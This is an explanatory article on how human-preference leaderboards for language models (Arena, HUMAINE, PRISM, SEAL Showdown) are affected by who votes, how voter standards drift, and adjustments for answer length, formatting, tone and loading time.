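The prompts did differ a lot between users. One user asked mainly about history and government, while another asked about more than 20 topics. Software sorted the writing into six styles, which Gârbacea and colleagues labelled theatrical, academic, fervent, hostile, inquisitive and fragmented. The fragmented style consists of incomplete sentences with little punctuation. Many people write to a chatbot as they would to a search engine, so this style may reflect habit more than taste in answers.

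The prediction was trained on 97 voters and tested on the other 18. Using a voter's topics and style reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with giving every voter the average scores. The test combined topics and style, so it doesn't show which topics or styles go with a preference for which models.

The improvement is probably overstated. Each voter was described by 778 numbers, many more than there were voters, and Gârbacea and colleagues chose the design of the prediction software by how well it did on the same 18 people they used to report the error. With enough designs to choose from, one will do well on 18 people by luck. A new group of voters would have been a much stronger test.

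Even if voters' rankings were reliably linked to the topics they ask about, the cause could be either their tasks or their tastes. A voter who asks only about history may rank the models differently because some models answer history questions better. Anyone else asking the same questions might then produce the same ranking, and a ranking by task would serve these voters well enough. Voters differ in taste only if their rankings still differ when they judge the same kind of prompt.

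### Unchanged models and harsher votes

Recounts can also follow voters over time, which matters because votes from 2023 and 2026 count towards the same leaderboard, although the voters and their expectations may have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026) examines the first 16 months of the log, from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that should not have changed during that time, either dated versions that a developer had promised to keep fixed or models whose files anyone could download.

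They then looked at how often voters chose "both are bad". Their regression gives each of the 2,231 model pairs its own starting level, so it compares votes only within the same pair, and the arrival of better or worse models does not affect the result. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

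The increase was 1.53 points a month for English prompts, 1.78 for Russian, 2.38 for Chinese and 3.75 for Korean. The gap between Korean and English is too large to be chance according to the reported standard errors, but the two groups judged different mixes of pairs.

Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had improved so much that one from August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Voters seem to have raised their standards about as quickly as the answers improved.

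#### New voters or new standards

A change in who votes could produce the same trend. If enthusiasts came first and sceptics later, verdicts would become harsher even if nobody changed their mind. The study distinguished between these explanations by following voter identifiers over time and looking at newcomers' first votes.

| Explanation | Same voter over time | First votes of newcomers |
|---|---|---|
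| Harsher people join the site | No change | Harsher |
| People tire of the site as they use it | Harsher | No change |
| People everywhere come to expect more | Harsher | Harsher |

Among 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. The strictest comparison, which used the same identifier judging the same pair more than a month apart, showed a rise of 2.30 points a month, but from only 11,642 votes. Newcomers' first votes also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival.

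The first two explanations could both be true, and together they would produce the same pattern as the third. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the change within voters, since the increase was still 1.50 points per month after the researchers adjusted for how many votes each identifier had already cast. Voters also didn't judge more harshly right after seeing a strong model, which suggests a slow change in expectations rather than a momentary contrast.

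The tests are limited because the identifiers track network addresses, not people. When a new person votes from a previously used address, a change of people looks like a change in one voter. Conversely, someone who has voted for a year and then moves house is counted as a first-time voter. Each test can therefore pick up part of the effect that the other is meant to isolate. The increase is hard to dismiss entirely, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from individuals changing their standards.

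The models treated as unchanged may also have changed, because a company can keep a model's version fixed and still alter its instructions or the permitted length of its answers. The researchers checked the answer lengths of 40 models, and only 8 were stable enough to pass their test. For pairs of those 8 models, the increase was 1.16 points a month, smaller than the main result but still clear. Prompts may have become harder as well. Controlling for language, subject, difficulty and length lowered the estimate only from 1.71 to 1.57, but the log has no text, and the labels can't capture everything that makes a prompt difficult.

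#### The effect on the ranking

Over 7.4 months of data from 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but when voters did choose a winner, they still picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. The estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points per month, and the 95% interval allows a total change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the whole period.

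This is some reassurance about the ranking. English's share of Arena's prompts fell substantially during roughly the same months, so the voters were changing considerably, but their choices between these models stayed stable on average. The stability doesn't extend to 2023, when the stronger model's share at one point fell 9.4 points below its level in May. Few people were voting then, and on a small set of models. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average, with votes on one pair of models becoming more one-sided and votes on another less so.

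Harsher voting can still reduce the gaps between scores if ties and rejections of both answers count as half a win for each model, as in Arena's older code. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that have a winner. If 70% of votes have a winner, it leads by about 83 points. If that share falls to 56%, as it roughly did over the 2024 data, the lead shrinks to about 66 points, even though the model still wins two-thirds of the votes that have a winner. The order stays the same, but point gaps from different years are not comparable.

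### People who never vote

Every recount uses only the votes cast, so it cannot show what non-voters prefer. If 10% of visitors vote, slightly above the rate in Arena's early figures, and model A wins 54% of the votes, A's support among all visitors could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%, depending on what the other 90% prefer. Narrowing this range, even to exclude its implausible extremes, requires an assumption about how non-voters resemble voters.

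Survey researchers sometimes use people who barely took part as a guide to those who did not take part at all, assuming the two groups are similar. Arena's log allows a similar comparison. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on unchanged pairs, and in any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than people who had voted fewer times. If this pattern extends to people who never vote, they may be easier to please than Arena's voters, but it does not indicate which of two answers they would choose.

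## Panels recruited to match a population

Researchers have to seek out people who never visit Arena to learn what they prefer. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for studies, does this with its leaderboard HUMAINE, introduced in September 2025. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report how 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged 28 models. All three work for Prolific, and they presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

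### How HUMAINE recruits and questions people

Petrova and colleagues built a stratified sample from 22 groups.

| Trait | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 34, 35 to 54, 55 and over | 18 to 34, 35 to 54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

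Each group had its own quota, and people who belonged to several groups could take part once for each group. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the task typically took 15 minutes.

Participants chose their own topic, and the site sent each message they typed to two unnamed models. The conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Software checked for one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and anyone who received three warnings had to leave the study. This affected fewer than 1.6% of participants.

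For each of five questions, they then chose the first model, the second or a tie. One question asked for the overall winner. The others covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. These four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings were correlated, so the researchers combined those qualities.

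The five merged questions still overlap. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the answers. Most people seem to form one general impression of which model was better, so five answers from one person are much weaker evidence than one answer from each of five people.

The number of distinct participants is also less certain than it looks. The paper's 119,890 judgments, at five per comparison, amount to 23,978 comparisons. That is barely more than one per participant, which is odd for a study that let people return. By June 2026 the number of comparisons had more than doubled, but Prolific counted 23,707 people, about 300 more than in the paper. The paper's count may include some people more than once.

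### Separating age, ethnicity and politics in one voter

A 25-year-old white Democrat who prefers model A might do so for reasons linked to age, ethnicity, politics or none of these. It takes many votes to tell which. If age is the reason, young Republicans will tend to share the preference and older Democrats won't. HUMAINE's statistical model makes all such comparisons at once, using every participant's votes.

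Each language model has a baseline strength, θ, and a small adjustment, positive or negative, for each demographic group. For a given participant, the calculation adds up a language model's adjustments for that person's age group, ethnic group and party. If u is the sum, the advantage of model A over model B with that participant is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

The division by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The advantage then gives the chance of each verdict:

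P(A wins) = exp(η) / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

The number ν is fitted to how often people choose a tie. In an invented example, two white Democrats differ only in age, and ν is 0.22.

| | Aged 25 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A's baseline lead over B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference in age adjustments | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Difference in ethnicity adjustments | −0.03 | −0.03 |
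| Difference in politics adjustments | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| η | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| A wins / tie / B wins | 55% / 10% / 35% | 44% / 10% / 46% |

With 28 models and 22 groups, each of the five questions has 616 adjustments, many of them based on few votes. The fitting procedure therefore treats large adjustments as unlikely unless the votes show otherwise. For each trait, it estimates how much the groups differ. It allows large age adjustments if age groups differ consistently, and otherwise pulls them towards zero. This method, called partial pooling, prevents a few lucky wins in one group from looking like a group preference.

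The adjustments for each trait average zero across its groups, so θ describes a model's strength when every group counts equally. The last step, post-stratification, weights each group by its share of the population instead. Suppose A's age adjustments exceed B's by 0.20, 0.05 and −0.25 from the youngest group to the oldest. In the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, 29% of adults are in the youngest group, 33% in the middle one and 38% in the oldest. The weighted average of the differences is about −0.02. Dividing it by √3 and adding the result to A's lead lowers the lead from 0.10 to about 0.09. The change is tiny because three equal age groups already resemble the adult population. Weighting by ethnicity can matter more, since equal quotas give small minorities a far larger share of the votes than they have of the population.

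Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census weights, but neither country's census asks which party people support. The weights for politics presumably come from another source. They are also less reliable, because party support changes faster than a population's age or ethnic makeup.

Reweighting each trait separately also assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Labour voter as on a Conservative. The researchers tested this assumption by comparing the actual tie rate for each combination of groups with the rate it would have if the separate effects added up. Combinations accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of traits.

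Chance could account for much of those percentages. In the US, no combination departed from its expected tie rate by more than 2.0 percentage points. The smallest American combinations had about 170 observations, so a tie rate of 11% would have a standard error of 2.4 points. The largest departure in the UK was 8.5 points, in the comparison of politics and ethnicity, where one combination had only 26 people. Tie rates are also an indirect test of whether groups prefer different models, because two groups can choose "tie" equally often and still differ in the models they prefer.

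### Age made the largest difference

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. The fitting procedure produces many sets of scores that are compatible with the votes, and Gemini was the strongest model in 95.6% of them. A DeepSeek model came second, followed by Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3, whose scores were too close to separate. The 95.6% accounts for chance in the votes but not for any difference between Prolific's participants and the public.

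Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by counting how many places each model's rank in a group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older participants in both countries.

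Some of this movement must be chance. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the six age groups, each group made about 4,000, which gives each model about 285 battles. By the formula used earlier for Arena's smaller lists, the margin of error is about ±40 points before any partial pooling, so two groups with identical preferences would rank the models somewhat differently. But chance alone should move ranks further between the eight ethnic groups, which are smaller on average, and ranks moved only half as far between them. Partial pooling complicates this comparison because it removes less noise from a trait with larger estimated effects, but age probably does make a real difference.

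The statistical model doesn't show why. It has no term for the topic of the conversation, so if older people asked about pensions more often, a language model that answered those questions better would appear to be more popular with older people in general.

Older people also chose a tie more often. The tie rate for the overall winner was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. On task performance it rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell the models apart on usefulness. Older participants may also be more willing to call a close contest a tie.

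65% of answers on trust, ethics and safety were ties, probably because conversations about recipes or sport rarely test a model's ethics. Rankings also varied between questions. Magistral Medium came second for adapting to the conversation, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust.

Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025) drew a more modest conclusion from an earlier set of votes on 27 models. It found that group differences were real but too small to fundamentally change the order at the top. It described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups. The later paper found slightly more disagreement between political groups than between ethnic ones, so it is evidently not well established which trait divides voters more.

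Rankings also differ by participants' country. By June 2026 HUMAINE covered 51 models, and Prolific found that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

HUMAINE and Arena roughly agree at the very top. Google's models held the first three places on HUMAINE in the summer of 2026 and the first two on Arena's text leaderboard that November. The comparison is loose because the dates and models differ. Even if the two leaderboards ranked shared models differently in the same month, HUMAINE's three-turn minimum or its topics could explain the difference as easily as its participants.

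### PRISM and participants from 75 countries

An older study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), recruited more widely and made a direct comparison with Arena. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, judged 21 models in November and December 2023. They came from Prolific and earned £9 an hour. Those in the UK and the US formed samples matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that a few countries with many Prolific members would not dominate. The study recruited only English speakers.

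Each participant held two conversations on any topic they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not decide the ratings.

Kirk and colleagues then computed rankings from different subsets of people. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These are notable cases, so they aren't directly comparable to HUMAINE's figure of 2.8 places, which is an average over all models. The regional groups were also small, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people were very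 noisy. Chance could explain much of a seven-place move among 21 models when it was found by looking through many groups.

The subject of the conversation also changed the ranking. Zephyr, an open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse.

To compare PRISM with Arena, Kirk and colleagues applied their own ranking method to Arena's public votes, so the formula can't explain any difference in the rankings. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than on Arena, and open models such as Zephyr ranked higher. This is good evidence that the two sources produce different rankings, but only weak evidence that the difference comes from who voted, because almost everything else differed too. Two-thirds of PRISM's conversations concerned values or controversy, while Arena's visitors asked more about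 tasks and code. PRISM's participants gave lower scores to models that refused to answer, and refusals are more likely on controversial subjects. The 50-word limit may also have hurt models that do best with long, detailed answers.

PRISM also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. From the US sample, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people, chose the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited others. When all 100 were men, the population as a whole tended to get a worse model than when the 100 came from the full sample. When all 100 were white, the chosen model suited the population slightly better on average but suited people who were not white less well.

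No model was the first choice of most people. Participants saw up to four answers to their opening message, and even the most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of receiving the highest rating when it was among them, compared with 25% for a random choice among four. Even if a ranking were perfectly representative, most people shown the top model's answer alongside three others would prefer one of the others.

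### Disagreement that current models don't reveal

HUMAINE and PRISM can record preferences only among the answers that models give. If all the models give similar answers, people with very different values may appear to agree.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, with four answers to each. Three differed in the values they expressed, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. In the researchers' hypothetical example, someone writes about struggling with a loss, and one answer offers comfort through faith while another offers secular advice.

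The analysis used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with physical and economic security to concern with self-expression. Within each of the five countries, people's choices were spread widely over both scales. The researchers then collected answers from 21 language models to the same prompts. In English, the scores of all 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, compared with only 41% of the participants' scores.

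The 41% is less certain than the sample of 15,000 suggests. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two scales, so each person made about seven choices on each. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the three edited answers, scores averaged over seven choices would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the spread between people is chance. The main analysis also left out every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary Llama answer, which means it excluded the cases in which people liked what models already provide. Neither problem affects the finding that the models cluster on one side, but that finding does depend on how accurately the GPT-4o judge classified the models' answers.

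Small differences between demographic groups in HUMAINE may mean that the groups want similar things, or that the 28 models offered them too little choice. Finding out which would require more varied answers from the models, rather than a better panel.

Zhang and colleagues used this idea to build a dataset called Community Alignment, for which they had a model write several answers that reflect different values. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset doesn't rank models, but at least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how far people disagree when the prompt and the answers are identical. Arena's log can't be used this way because visitors write their own prompts, so two voters who disagree have nearly always read different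 text.

### Who joins a paid panel

Members of paid panels also select themselves, first by joining and then by accepting a particular study. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares answers to a survey given in late 2024 to 1,510 American adults from Prolific, recruited through its "Representative Sample" option, and to 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos.

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
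|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
| Worked with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Had a bachelor's degree or more | 51% | 39% |
| Had not finished high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |

The Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex, but its members had much more experience with AI. The two samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the survey's questions. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap between the samples' answers. For moral concern about AI, they explained about 4% of it.

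HUMAINE weights its results by age, ethnicity and politics, but not by experience with chatbots or by education, which SEAL Showdown takes from its users' résumés. Petrova and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write, in a summary on Prolific's website, that post-stratification makes the leaderboard reflect "the population rather than the sample". If frequent users of AI prefer different answers from beginners, HUMAINE's ranking is skewed towards the frequent users' preferences, as Arena's probably is.

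How far it leans is unknown. The survey asked about attitudes to AI, such as whether governments should ban sentient systems, and someone can worry about AI without preferring a different answer to a question about travel. Ipsos's members also volunteered, so they are an imperfect standard. If the target population is chatbot users rather than all adults, a panel of people who have used chatbots may be the better match.

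Paying participants affects what they ask as well as who takes part. Arena's visitors usually arrive with a question or out of curiosity, while HUMAINE's participants have to think of a topic because the study requires one. Information seeking made up 71.5% of their conversations and technical assistance 2.4%. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%. Coding is much more common on Arena. HUMAINE's conversations may be closer to what most people would ask a chatbot, but its results are of little use to a programmer. Participants also have less reason to check an answer about a disease that nobody in their family has.

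On the other hand, payment brings in people who would never vote without pay, and a minimum of three turns gives them more to judge than a single answer. A quota also limits how much one enthusiast can contribute, and Arena has no such limit.

HUMAINE's claims of representativeness cover only the US and the UK. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* mentions participants from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East, North Africa and Chinese expatriate communities. People who have moved abroad are an unreliable guide to the preferences of those who stayed, and US and UK census weights can't correct for the absence of other countries.

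Prolific also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells custom evaluations that use HUMAINE's method, and it warns customers that their existing data may reflect "whoever was easiest to recruit". A finding that demographic groups disagree helps it sell demographically balanced panels. However, the company has published the votes, so others can recount them, and has reported results that make demographics look less important.

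The main advantage of a recruited panel is that its errors are easier to see. Anyone who objects to HUMAINE's weights can apply different ones. For example, a health service for older people could count only the votes of people aged 55 and over. Nobody outside Arena can do this with Arena's votes, because the public log doesn't include age. Even when only some of its members' traits are known, a panel is a better basis for a claim about a country's adults than a much larger crowd about whom nothing is known.

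### Whether the differences would change a reader's choice

*The State of HUMAINE* reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge models, yet some models rank three or four places higher in one of the study's two countries than in the other. Prolific explains that a small bias in each person's choices adds up over thousands of votes.

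A difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting one person's vote and still rearrange the top of a leaderboard. Suppose two groups of equal size compare models A and B, and A wins 55% of the votes in one group and 45% in the other. Knowing a voter's group then explains 1% of the variation in the votes, but A leads by 35 points in the first group and trails by 35 in the second. That 70-point difference is much larger than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026.

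Prolific's own 1% differs slightly from this figure. The detailed results behind it show that demographics are only weakly linked to how much people write in optional comments and to how they weigh the separate questions, but they don't measure which model a person picks.

*GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports estimated win rates between models as of July 2026, when the table had grown to 54 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat, in 11th place, beats GPT-5.6 Terra, in 27th, 57% of the time, and Terra beats GPT-5.6 Sol, in 38th, 61% of the time. A difference of one place therefore corresponded to between 0.4 and 1 percentage points in win rate. Places on the earlier table of 28 models were about twice as far apart, so the average shift of 2.8 places between age groups corresponds to roughly 2 to 5 points. A model that would win 50 of 100 contests in the population as a whole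 might win 53 in one age group.

For most readers, that is too little to change a sensible choice. Someone aged 60 who followed the overall HUMAINE ranking would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also first among older people. An American aged 25 would have found Magistral Medium first in their age group, but probably wouldn't have noticed much difference between the two models. Price, speed, or skill at a particular task could easily matter more.

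The differences matter more to an organization that chooses one model for many people of a similar age. Magistral Medium ranked second among young Britons and tenth among older ones, a gap of roughly 7 to 15 percentage points by the same conversion. A British service for pensioners could end up with a noticeably worse model if it relied on the votes of people in their twenties. The differences also matter to developers who advertise first place, because a drop of two or three places is enough to lose it.

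## Preference for length and formatting, and rankings that adjust for it

Prolific gets a different ranking by recruiting different voters, while Arena keeps its voters and adjusts the scores for their apparent preference for long, heavily formatted answers. *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by Arena's creators at LMSYS, attributes two puzzling rankings partly to style. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested.

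### Adding style to the regression

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, a − b. Style control replaces that difference with a longer sum:

(a − b) + c₁ × length + c₂ × lists + c₃ × headers + c₄ × bold

"Length" is how much longer A's answer was than B's in that battle. The other terms compare the two answers' use of Markdown, the simple markup that a chat window displays as headings, bold text and lists. The coefficients c₁ to c₄ measure how much each difference affects the votes. The fitting procedure estimates them together with the scores, so the scores describe contests between answers of equal length and formatting.

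LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total, as (A − B)/(A + B). It counted length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A 20-token gap is 0.02 on this measure for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalized the values, presumably by giving each feature an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all battles. If so, each coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation.

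| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Coefficient, Markdown features only | Effect of one standard deviation in an even contest, all four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 56.2% wins, 43 points |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 50.8% wins, 5 points |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 50.6% wins, 4 points |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 50.5% wins, 3 points |

With a length coefficient of 0.249, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer has a 56.2% chance of winning, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)) = 0.562. That advantage equals 43 rating points (0.249 × 174). LMSYS didn't publish the size of the standard deviation. If it was 0.3 on the relative scale, the longer answer would have nearly twice as many tokens as the shorter one.

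An advantage of 43 points exceeds the 26-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. But length is a poor predictor of any single vote. If relative length follows a bell curve, always guessing that voters will prefer the longer of two answers from evenly matched models would be right about 55% of the time.

It is hard to say how much length and each formatting feature contribute, because answers with many lists tend to be long. Formatting seems unimportant next to length when the regression includes both, since an answer one standard deviation ahead on lists, headers and bold text together gains only 13 points. The gain rose to 37 points when LMSYS left length out, because the regression then attributes some of the effect of length to the lists. LMSYS gave no margins of error for the coefficients.

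The regression estimates the effect of length from models whose answers vary in length. If a model beats the same opponent more often when its answer is the longer one, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. If a model's answers are always long, its wins could come from the length or from better content, and the regression can't separate the two.

Suppose model A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 55% of their battles. Without style control, A leads by 35 points. Style control deducts 43 points for the extra length, so A trails by 8.

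### The August 2024 rankings

Style control moved some well-known models a long way. LMSYS also adjusted for length and Markdown separately.

| Model | Plain rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for Markdown | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
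| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length and formatting may help explain both puzzles. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh, and both Claude models rose. xAI's Grok-2 mini fell furthest, from sixth to eighteenth. On the list for hard prompts, GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

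LMSYS named Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but in its own figures the model stayed sixth overall and moved up only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

Changes in rank exaggerate some of these shifts. Arena gave models the same rank when it couldn't separate them statistically, so five models shared sixth place on the unadjusted list. A modest loss of points could break such a tie and put a model behind several others at once. The ranking was more stable at the top, where ChatGPT-4o stayed first and two experimental versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second.

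### From an option to the default

At first, style control was an extra view. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2025, stored on Hugging Face, sorts the models by plain rank and gives the style-controlled rank in a second column. A preview of xAI's Grok 3 ranked first without style control and third with it.

Arena must have made style control the default some time between then and August 26, 2025, because on that day it returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry ranking. It had found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. The main text list has apparently kept style control since. In 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared in the site's top ten but not in the downloadable style-controlled table. A user called andreferretti reported the mismatch as an error in *Text style control is out of sync*, and someone from Arena updated the table.

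The style features that Arena still adjusts for appear to be length, lists, headers and bold text. The terms it added in May 2026 correct for other influences on the vote.

Arena publishes past leaderboards with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, so readers can compare the two lists for a given date. The choice of list can easily affect the top ranks. If length still affected scores as much as it did in August 2024, a difference in length of 0.6 standard deviations would change a score by as much as the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

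### Cheerful answers and emoji

In 2025 Arena extended the method to tone, after noticing that newer models sounded more emotional than older ones. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Arena also counted emoji and added both measures to the regression. After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

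Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

These win rates don't account for which model wrote the answer. Newer models were both more capable and more expressive, so a cheerful answer was also more likely to come from a strong model. The regression deals with this better because it gives each model its own score, and Arena still found that a positive tone had a strong positive effect. In a separate analysis of Arena's votes, Caoui similarly found that voters preferred a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly disliked negative or tentative answers. The dislike of tentative answers could be a problem when the honest answer is uncertain.

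Arena announced that it would soon add sentiment control to every category. However, its dataset of past leaderboards has versions with and without style control but none adjusted for sentiment.

### Length, formatting and waiting time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that the company's contributors, who vote in the middle of their own chats, tend to prefer long answers, as Arena's visitors do. The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the one on the right, but only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

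Assuming that an answer's side of the screen doesn't affect votes, the longer answer won 67% of these comparisons, the shorter one won 20%, and 13% were ties. Excluding ties, the longer answer won 77%, equivalent to a lead of about 210 rating points. But these are extreme cases, since 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words. The models that write the most may also answer better.

Scale AI adjusts its ranking for differences between answers in token count, number of Markdown elements, and loading time. Arena divides the difference in tokens by the total, but Scale AI uses the raw difference, so 200 extra tokens count the same whether the shorter answer has 50 tokens or 5,000.

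| Model | Plain rank | Length | Markdown | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

In the September 2025 rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most support from voters but ranked fourth after all three adjustments, mainly because Google's models wrote the longest answers.

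Adjusting for sparse formatting raised OpenAI's o3 four places, but the other two adjustments lowered it back to its original rank. Its formatting was sparse partly because o3 and the smaller o4-mini often returned plain text through the interface that Scale used, and Scale showed voters that text unchanged. If a developer displayed o3's answers with proper formatting, people might therefore like it better than its unadjusted rank suggests.

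Voters on Showdown also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful work, but allows that a factor missing from the regression may play a part. One candidate is prompt difficulty. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, are slow, and on Showdown the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Voters may have preferred slower answers to those prompts because the answers were better.

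Caoui's Arena estimates suggest the opposite. Among models with equal scores on standard tests, voters liked reasoning models less, which he attributes to their slower responses. He infers the effect of waiting from the type of model, while Scale measured loading time directly, and the two sites show answers differently. Randomly delaying some answers would show whether waiting itself gains or loses votes.

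Adjusting for loading time moves the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. This could be a correction or an error, depending on what loading time represents. LMSYS concedes that the choice of what to adjust for partly depends on interpretation, and in this case the choice affects the ranking as much as some differences between models do.

### How much users gain from better content

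Style control attributes everything outside its few style features to the strength of the model. Caoui uses the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and coding to examine how much of people's growing satisfaction comes from more capable models and how much from more pleasant text.

He uses Arena's votes to estimate how much people value properties of an answer, such as its formatting, readability and tone, and properties of the model that wrote it. He lets these values vary with the prompt, since someone who asks for a short script wants something different from someone planning a trip. He then calculates each model's value to a user whose prompts resemble the mix on ChatGPT, and compares the models available in July 2024 with those available in July 2025.

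The benefit per user rose by 38% if people pick the best model for every prompt, and by 54% if they stay with one company. Caoui converts this to dollars using a survey estimate that the average American user got $98 a month of value from language models in 2024, which makes the gain worth about $37 a month in the first case and $53 in the second.

Model intelligence accounts for 61% of the gain for the average user, and its share is 71% for coding and 68% for mathematics. Caoui uses "intelligence" to mean test scores, reasoning ability, and the amount of text a model can take in at once. Tone, readability and formatting account for 44% to 47% of the gain for practical guidance, such as advice on a personal problem.

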